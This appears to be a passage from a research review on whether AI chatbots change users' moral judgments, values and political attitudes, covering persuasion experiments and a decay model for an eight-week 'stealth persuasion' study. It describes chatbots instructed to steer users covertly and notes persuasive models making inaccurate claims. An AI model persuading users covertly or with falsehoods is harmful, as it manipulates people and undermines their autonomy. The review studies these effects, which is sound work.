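Some philosophers also argue that the pill increased acceptance of homosexuality by separating sex from reproduction. The idea that the two are separate may have helped campaigners later, but American tolerance of gay relationships was falling in the 1980s and rose sharply only after 1991, three decades after the pill went on sale. After such a long delay, any effect of the pill is very hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that happened in those years. Better control over pregnancy probably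 weakened the norm against premarital sex, but how much of that change was due to the pill is unknown.

### What carries over to AI assistants

The Brazilian evidence suggests that the incidental details in an AI system's writing may matter as well as its arguments. Globo's writers never advised anyone to have fewer children, but nearly every heroine had one child or none. When an assistant writes bedtime stories, sample budgets and wedding speeches, it also depicts families of particular sizes with particular spending habits. These details could affect what users consider normal without users noticing any message.

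AI's effect on values might well be small. Globo accounted for a twentieth of the fall in Brazilian women's births. If AI accounted for the same share of the change in a typical American attitude, which is 0.19 SD over thirty years, it would contribute about 0.01 SD, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. This estimate is crude because AI differs from a soap opera in ways that could make its influence stronger or weaker.

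| | Television or radio drama | Social media feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the user | No | To clicks and viewing time | To what the user says |
| Fits content to the person | No | Selects from existing posts | Writes new text for each user |
| Neighbours see the same thing | Usually | Partly | Rarely |
| Who produces the content | A few broadcasters | Millions of users, ranked by a few companies | Models from a few companies |

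An AI assistant can answer the objections a particular user has, whereas a character in *Musekeweya* could only address those the scriptwriters had foreseen. But users also steer the conversation. They can ask for the case against what the assistant has just told them, or phrase a question so that the answer supports what they already think.

Tailoring AI's examples to each user could make them more convincing. In Brazil, television programmes had the strongest effect on women who resembled the heroine, and researchers detected no effect from imported programmes set in other countries. An AI assistant can give examples about a family like the user's, living in the same town. But if it also adapts its values to each user, the changes in users' values may cancel out across a population.

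Privacy probably weakens AI's influence on the kind of norms that changed in Rwanda, because users don't know what an assistant has told their neighbours. But people may be more honest about their doubts in private, so their personal beliefs could be easier to influence than those of the Rwandan listeners. Privacy also makes the content harder to study. La Ferrara and colleagues could code 115 novelas because everyone had seen the same episodes, but outside researchers cannot see most conversations with AI.

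AI models come from a small number of companies, much as Globo had a near-monopoly on novelas. X's algorithm could promote conservative posts only if somebody had written them, but an AI company's model produces the text itself, and a change to that model can reach all its users within days. It therefore matters a great deal whether different companies' models lean the same way.

AI's rapid spread also makes its influence on values harder to measure. Globo's television signal took more than twenty years to spread across Brazil, so economists could compare places that received it with thousands that did not yet. ChatGPT became available in most of the world almost at once. Italy's regulator had it blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023, which was far too short to reveal any effect on values.

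## Can a conversation with an AI change moral judgments?

To measure AI's influence, researchers have had to run experiments that randomly assign who talks to an AI and about what. Most of these experiments concern politics. Only a few have measured moral judgments or value priorities, and the smallest of those produced the most striking result.

### Five-minute arguments about minor wrongs

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. In each of eight rounds, they read about a minor wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, talked to a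 chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the same case again.

In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the case. In the other four, the control rounds, it made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. When discussing the case, the chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under or the chance to put things right. It tried to raise first ratings below 5 by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties that come with a job. If the first rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed not to reveal which way it was pushing.

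Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

| Average immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The strictness row covers only 26 people because the other 21 had rated none of the discussed cases below 5.

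Teng and colleagues overstate these effects by describing them as large and growing. The change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction. The effects look large, at 0.7 to more than 2 SD, because sorting ratings into high and low and averaging them for each person makes people look more alike than they are. In a pilot test, individual ratings of these cases had SDs of 2.0 to 2.8 points. Relative to those SDs, ratings had moved after two weeks by about 0.2 to 0.3 SD towards leniency and 0.5 to 0.7 SD towards strictness.

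The chatbot had little lasting effect on how much punishment people wanted. Just after the conversations, ratings had moved slightly in the direction it argued for, but two weeks later they did not differ overall from the control. People it had pushed towards strictness wanted more punishment after two weeks (4.25, up from 3.23) but had shown no significant increase straight after the conversation, which is an odd pattern for persuasion.

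Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the steering, but don't report asking them directly.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot when people rate again. Suppose a woman's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is a 6. One day she remembers a teacher she hated and gives an 8. Two weeks later she has forgotten about him and gives a 6 or a 7. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It affects any group that researchers pick for its extreme answers, because such a group includes disproportionately many people whose answers were extreme only that day.

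The size of the drift depends on how closely people's ratings on two occasions agree, which the correlation *r* measures:

expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

First ratings in the experiment averaged about 6. The table applies the formula to the two groups, assuming that no chatbot said anything about the cases.

| Correlation between the two occasions | Expected after a first rating of 7.5 | Expected after a first rating of 3.2 |
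|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| *Actual ratings after two weeks* | *6.8* | *4.7* |

Regression to the mean would produce the entire two-week effect if the correlation were 0.5, more than half of it if the correlation were 0.7, and about a fifth if it were 0.9. Teng and colleagues do not report the correlation. A value of 0.5 would be low, but it is possible because participants had only 13 seconds for each rating and the researchers had picked cases that people rate near the middle of the scale.

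The small-talk rounds don't rule this out, even though their average rating barely moved. High ratings drift down and low ones drift up, so the changes largely cancel in the average.

The paper's summary score has the same flaw. It expresses each change as a share of the first rating. When the chatbot had argued about the case, any move in its direction counts as positive, but in the small-talk rounds every fall counts as negative. For example, if one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4, the average score is 0.23 when the chatbot had argued for those changes but 0.10 when it had made small talk. The actual two-week scores were 0.16 after argument and 0.03 after small talk, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers.

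Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by splitting the small-talk ratings at 5, to compare high ratings with high and low with low. Over the five minutes of conversation, the small-talk ratings stayed the same while the others moved in both directions. This is good but imperfect evidence that the arguments had an immediate effect, because people who have just chatted about dogs can repeat the number they gave five minutes earlier, whereas any discussion of the case, even a neutral one, might make them think again.

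The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the small-talk rounds fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern would appear if the small-talk ratings were falling toward the level that the chatbot had already brought the others to. Testing this would mean comparing the total change from first rating to last in the two kinds of round, which the supplement does not do. For low ratings, the comparison between the second and third ratings was also inconclusive, with only about 20 people.

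A better experiment would have the chatbot push half of the ratings away from the middle. Regression to the mean would pull those ratings back, so a lasting shift away from the middle would be convincing evidence of persuasion even in a fairly small sample.

The immediate effect is less surprising, since Rahman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an AI's advice on a moral dilemma shifts people's later judgments towards that advice. Landes, Francis and Everett summarise their findings in the title of their 2026 paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

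### Value priorities after neutral advice

A person can come to judge a manager more leniently for promoting his own relative without caring less about fairness. Researchers who want to know whether AI changes values therefore have to measure the values themselves. Rahman and colleagues did this using chatbots instructed not to persuade.

Their 200 American participants each read three real requests for advice, slightly edited, in which someone's own interests conflicted with their obligations to other people. One came from someone who had been offered a better job in another city but whose partner preferred to stay. Another concerned an 18-year-old who wanted to be a personal trainer while his stepfather pressed him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who looked after a disabled sibling had signed a lease two hours away. After each request, participants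 wrote advice and then completed a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

AI was involved only in the second request. 150 people were randomly assigned to discuss it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. All three models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 people read a fixed text, also written by AI, that laid out the considerations in the request.

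Compared with the group that only read, people who talked with an AI gave more priority afterward to values that concern their own interests and less to values that concern other people. The shift was 0.51 SD with ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini. Almost all of the shift came from the values of power and achievement. Concern for others lost priority mainly because people rated other values higher; they hardly lowered their ratings of concern for others.

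After the third request, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the reading group had almost disappeared. About two-thirds of the gap closed because people who had talked to an AI moved back, and the rest because the reading group moved toward them. The final stage took about six minutes. An attitude in the General Social Survey typically moves 0.19 SD in thirty years. These conversations produced at least twice that much movement, but the effect had almost disappeared before the end of a half-hour session.

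Three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction, which is a reason to take the result seriously. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models reflect the outlook of the rich Western societies whose writing they were trained on. But the conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, and spending more time thinking about someone else's career may itself have brought ambition to mind. The experiment can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of the extra thinking.

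The AI influenced the advice people wrote, which shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation about the same request with the same model. But neither people's advice nor their rankings of their values became more alike. How much someone liked the AI did not predict how far their priorities moved.

The Hong Kong participants judged the same eight cases again, so anyone who had heard a good excuse for the manager could reuse it, while the Americans went on to judge a different person with a different problem. This may explain why the Hong Kong result seemed to last two weeks and the American one about six minutes. An argument can change someone's judgment of one case without changing how much weight they give to fairness or ambition in the next. Hong Kong also showed no clear lasting effect on punishment, which fits a change that was narrow,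 if it lasted at all.

That reading is plausible but unproven, because only the Hong Kong chatbot was meant to persuade anyone, and it might have changed people's general values too. A study could test this by having a chatbot argue about the manager and then, two weeks later, giving participants new cases and Schwartz's questionnaire.

### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI can also influence people by finishing their sentences. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that Jakesch had biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held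 that opinion.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to more serious subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The subjects included the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The attitudes people expressed in a survey after writing had moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If that figure is right, the shift equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as much as many chatbots achieve by arguing openly.

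In their summary of the study, Rahman and colleagues report that most participants were unaware of the influence, that telling people about the assistant's bias did not reduce its influence, and that suggestions appearing as people typed changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Older psychology research suggests a possible reason: people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have just written. Someone watching for bias may still see nothing wrong with each suggestion.

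Suspicion does seem to protect people from being persuaded when an AI openly argues with them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes short conversations in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In this case the protection also had a drawback, because ChatGPT was defending the view that most economists hold.

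### When the AI argues openly

Experiments on *overt persuasion* are far larger. In these, an AI argues for a position on a topic that the user has been asked to discuss. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI instructed to argue one side, and rate it again.

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 AI models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 8.6 points, and a later version by 11.8. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

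In the British samples, conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same AI. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, but the British samples were large enough to detect smaller differences.

These figures are points on an agreement scale, so they are not comparable with Gallup's percentages of people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) does report percentages of people, from two experiments with 19,145 Americans. A conversation with an AI raised the share who would let unauthorised immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short campaign video. It raised the share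 opposed to a $15 minimum wage by 14 points, compared with about 6 for an advert in an earlier study. The shifts after AI conversations are roughly two to three times the median change in answers to a General Social Survey question over thirty years, but the experiments measured views immediately after the conversation.

People are harder to persuade about politicians they already know well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a leading candidate in U.S. and Polish presidential elections and a Canadian federal election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Americans who opposed the AI's candidate moved by roughly two to four points out of 100, and those who already supported that candidate hardly moved. In Canada and Poland, the share of people who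 said they would vote for a candidate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher if the AI had argued for that candidate than if it had argued for the rival.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research by Vargiu and Nai, reports that conversations with chatbots about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts in opinion. Most voters had presumably thought far less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. If AI most easily sways people whose views are not yet settled, it may have the most influence on new moral questions, including those that AI itself raises.

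The voters also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and they were taking part in a study. Outside experiments, people who dislike a candidate can close the chat.

### Better than professional persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions and competed for cash prizes. They also included professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

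| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. AI also persuaded people to give money to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

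The people in this comparison were strangers typing to each other. Friends, relatives and priests have advantages that a debater in a chat window lacks, so the result doesn't mean that AI is more persuasive than the people who normally shape someone's morals.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

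The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Telling an AI to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Giving the AI personal information about the user added less than half a point. In Canada, an AI arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them.

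The claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues found that instructing models to use information made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11. Across their conversations, opinions moved furthest when the AI urged people to take some action, such as signing a petition, but moved no further when it used sources and numbers. These last two findings are correlations, and the AI may have urged action mainly when the user already seemed to be changing their mind.

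In the 2025 experiments, *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's own moral concerns, was less effective than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. If people were persuaded mostly by facts, many of them probably changed their beliefs about what a policy would do rather than their values. A woman who cares about the poor might turn against a higher minimum wage because an AI convinced her that it would reduce employment.

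Research on conspiracy theories also shows how much AI can change beliefs by disputing facts. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that people believed conspiracy theories less after conversations in which GPT-4 addressed their own reasons for believing them, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and other colleagues have since found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Such beliefs can affect how people treat others, for example if they decide that doctors are murderers, but a person can give one up without changing any of their values.

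### How much is left after a month, and after ten

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. In Lin and colleagues' research, about a third of the shift remained after a month.

The comparison with expert humans has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a *retention* of 14%. The margin of error is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. There was also no detectable effect on donations about four and a half months after those conversations.

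Retention of 14% is low, but higher than the one-month figures might suggest. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of an effect fades within weeks while a small part fades much more slowly or not at all. In panel surveys, similarly, most people returned to a settled view and a few changed permanently.

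An effect can also last without changing which side people take. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which conversations with GPT-4 made participants less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. Conversations intended to increase their confidence failed to do so.

This makes the Hong Kong result look stranger. In the large political experiments, most of a conversation's effect disappeared within a month. A five-minute chat whose effect was, if anything, larger after two weeks would be a remarkable exception. Regression to the mean, however, predicts that ratings will keep drifting towards the middle as people forget what they first said.

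### Which experiments measured values?

| Experiment | What people rated | Kind of measure | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Eight minor wrongs | Moral judgments of particular cases | Two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Schwartz's portraits | Value priorities | One task later |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The death penalty and other policies | Attitudes | Survey after writing |
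| Chen and colleagues | Two policies | Attitudes | Immediately |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidates and a ballot measure | Attitudes and voting intentions | One month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 707 political statements | Attitudes | One month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Ten policies, and donations | Attitudes and behaviour | About ten months |

Only Rahman and colleagues measured values, and theirs is the only effect known to have vanished within minutes. This doesn't show that values are harder for AI to change than opinions, because their chatbots weren't meant to change anyone's mind, while those in the political experiments were meant to be as persuasive as possible.

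Attitudes are also hard to separate from morals. Whether the state may execute murderers is both a policy question and a moral one, and a lasting change of mind about it would matter even if a person's underlying values stayed the same.

None of these experiments measured moral norms. Researchers could measure them by asking participants how their neighbours would react to the teacher with the ruler, as well as what the participants themselves think of him.

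## What do weeks of ordinary AI use do, and what would that amount to over decades?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers picked the topic and paid people to discuss it with an AI. People who open a chatbot for their own reasons mostly want information or help with work, and months may pass before any particular moral or political question comes up. The effect of ordinary AI use therefore depends on both how often such questions come up and how persuasive the answers are.

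### How many adults use AI

About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them daily, according to a survey of 5,119 people (*Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them at work. Fewer used them for news (13%) or emotional support (10%). Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so AI also reaches some people who never use a chatbot.

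Estimates of heavy use vary a lot. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that 8% of American adults used AI at least six days a week in March 2026, based on polling by the research group Epoch AI and the firm Ipsos. That is about a third of the share who reported daily use in the other survey a month earlier, though differences in the questions may explain the gap. By August, the share in the Epoch AI poll had reached 19%.

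Use also varies with age, as figures for ChatGPT in Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) show.

| % of US adults who ever use ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| 18–29 | 33 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| 30–49 | 21 | 27 | 41 | 55 |
| 50–64 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 37 |
| 65 and over | 4 | 6 | 10 | 19 |

Pew changed its question in 2026, so the last column is not strictly comparable with the others. If chatbots have begun to change opinions, most of the change so far should be among adults under 50. That may remain true for a while, because Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year.

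### How often do moral questions come up?

Anthropic classified about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to a University of Michigan summary, the main subjects were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%). Ethics and spirituality were among five smaller categories that made up the remaining quarter, so explicit requests for ethical or spiritual guidance were at most about 1.4% of all conversations. But many moral questions would have fallen into other categories. For example, whether to take a job far from one's partner counts as a question about careers or relationships.

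Politics is rarer or about as common, depending on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter freesystems, found that politics was the main topic of about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic later used a broader definition and found that about 5.75% of American conversations in the last week of September touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation (cited in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

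At these shares, someone who has ten conversations a week would ask for personal guidance about 30 times a year, have another 30 conversations that touch on politics or social issues, and ask for a voting recommendation once every 19 years. Real use is much less even. One liberal voter asked Claude how to help stop a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude told her to vote for the incumbent (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Elections also increase the political share of conversations, which rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, according to freesystems.

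Many frequent chatbot users regularly ask for advice. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never asked. These participants were not typical, though, since 87% used chatbots at least a few times a week for some purpose.

Religious people seem especially likely to seek moral advice from AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). Most of this link came from a general habit of seeking moral advice, since people who consulted many other sources, such as friends and family, tended to consult chatbots too. Religious people were also more inclined to see chatbots as moral authorities.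 *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports a poll by the Christian research firm Barna in which 30% of American adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other moral advisers rather than replacing them. Their surveys support this for 2025, but they interviewed each person only once, so they can't show whether the balance between AI and other advisers is shifting. If the conclusion holds, the people who ask AI most often about right and wrong also hear the most competing advice, which should weaken AI's influence on them.

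### An assistant that argues in passing

The most informative experiment on ordinary use tested *stealth persuasion*, in which an AI assistant argues for a position in passing when a conversation offers an opportunity, without disclosing that it is doing so. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

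Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, from August to September 2026. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they chose.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
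| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of a basic income | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the user's view of a basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They instructed the stealth chatbot to add one or two sentences against the user's position when a conversation already touched on those subjects. It was told to do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening.

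Participants answered three questions about a basic income at the end of the eight weeks, and again after the chat in the final survey. The first set of answers measures the stealth effect, and the second measures the effect of the open argument.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Margin of error (95%) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
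| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error (95%) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A typical attitude in the General Social Survey takes about five years to move by 0.034 SD, so the stealth effect would matter if it lasted and grew with further weeks of use. But the effect was barely statistically significant, and the one-point shift in support for monthly payments was not significant.

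### Why the stealth effect was small

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention a basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with these changes, a basic income appeared in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

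Even conversations that mentioned the subject did not always include an argument for the assigned side. The chatbot clearly argued that side at least once with 44% of the stealth group, and the group as a whole averaged 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks. Most other political subjects would have given it even fewer chances to argue. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

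Lack of exposure explains only some of the gap between stealth and overt persuasion. Even among people who received an argument from the chatbot, Velez and colleagues estimate a stealth effect of 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The stealth arguments were also brief. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named a basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

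Timing probably matters too. The overt conversation took place minutes before people answered the questions, while a stealth argument might have been weeks old. The estimated stealth effect was 0.099 SD among participants whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. Velez and colleagues caution that participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect of each mention faded within days or weeks.

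The experiment found no sign that the effect grew over time. In seven weekly surveys, estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none differed significantly from zero. Participants whose earlier conversations contained the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest (1.87 against 0.78), but the effect on them was no larger.

Neither result is strong evidence that the effects of repeated persuasion don't accumulate. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, participants with the most openings would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than those with the fewest, a difference too small for this experiment to detect. The weekly surveys had margins of error above ±0.03 SD, so they could easily have missed a gradual rise to 0.034 SD.

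### What follows for ordinary use

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots could sway a democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue more openly, and users would notice. Even with the restrained persuasion in this experiment, the stealth group was more likely to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They used it as much as the control group did during the experiment, but all participants were being paid to use it. Outside auditors could also detect a change in a chatbot's answers.

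The sample limits how far these numbers apply to the wider public. Fewer than one in a thousand invited people enrolled, and the final sample was 52% Democrats and 16% Republicans. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues more polarised than a basic income. A determined company might produce larger effects than the study did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to.

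Their conclusion is convincing for a covert campaign on one policy, but influencing values is different. An AI needs an opening to mention a basic income, whereas almost any answer about a job, a marriage or an elderly parent gives more weight to some values than to others. On Claude, requests for personal guidance alone are nearly twice as common as mentions of a basic income were in the experiment. A consistent bias towards achievement over loyalty would also be harder for users to notice than a stray remark about cash payments. Auditors could detect it more easily than users could, because it would show up in answers on many subjects.

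### From eight weeks to thirty years

No experiment has lasted anywhere near thirty years, so any figure for that period is an illustration and depends heavily on its assumptions. The simplest assumption is that nothing fades. Thirty years contain 195 eight-week periods, so a change of 0.034 SD in each would add up to about 6.6 SD. That total is absurdly large, at six times the thirty-year equivalent of the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage.

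Suppose instead that a constant share *r* of any effect survives each week, and that the AI delivers the same dose of persuasion every week. After eight weeks the effect is 0.034 SD. Eight weeks later, 0.034 × *r*⁸ of this is left, and the AI has added another 0.034. Each further period adds the same amount to a shrinking remainder of everything before it, so the total approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = 0.034 / (1 − *r*⁸)

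Velez and colleagues had planned to measure how long the stealth effect lasted, but cancelled that survey because the effect was so small. An earlier trial on the same platform did include a follow-up. For about a week in July, researchers paid participants to raise the subject of social media and mental health with the chatbot, which told half of them about the benefits and gave the other half a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.168 SD afterwards and by 0.101 SD three weeks later.

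So 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Solving *r*³ = 0.60 gives an *r* of about 0.844, which puts the ceiling at about 0.046 SD. Opinion would shift by 0.043 SD in the first sixteen weeks, and the remaining three decades would add almost nothing.

| Share surviving each week (*r*) | Time until half the effect is gone | Total after thirty years (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.844 | 4 weeks | 0.046 |
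| 0.90 | 7 weeks | 0.06 |
| 0.976 | 29 weeks | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 0.44 |
| 1 (nothing fades) | Never | 6.6 |

A ceiling of 0.046 SD, or roughly 2 percentage points on an evenly divided question, is about a quarter of the historical median of 0.19 SD. Stealth persuasion at this dose could match that median only if half of its effect lasted more than six months.

The social media trial gives only a rough estimate of *r*. In later surveys, the difference between its two groups was 0.06 to 0.08 SD between five and eight weeks after the first measurement, and 0.03 SD after nine. Depending on the survey used, *r* ranges from 0.81 to 0.90, and the ceiling from 0.04 to 0.06 SD. The weekly doses in the main experiment were also unequal, because exposure increased in the last three weeks. If those three weeks produced the whole effect and the AI kept up that pace, the ceiling would be about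 0.085 SD.

### What the formula leaves out

Every total in the table is proportional to the 0.034 SD that the experiment measured. The margin of error includes zero, so the true totals may also be zero. At the upper end of the margin, the totals would double, and the ceiling for an *r* of 0.844 would be 0.093 SD.

The totals also describe individual users, not a society. Because the stealth chatbot argued against each person's own view, its effects on supporters and opponents of a basic income could largely cancel out in the national average, which is what the historical rates measure. To move that average, an AI would have to push nearly everyone the same way, including people who already agree with it. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they would feel no direct effect. But users might pass some of their new opinions on to friends and family, which the formula also ignores.

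More persuasive models would increase the maximum possible effect. The platform's default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude Sonnet 5. When Velez and colleagues had each model argue openly about a basic income in a separate test, DeepSeek shifted opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD. But even a more persuasive model would have an effect only if people raised the subject. If effects faded as quickly as in the social media trial, stealth persuasion would have to become about four times as effective to match the historical median.

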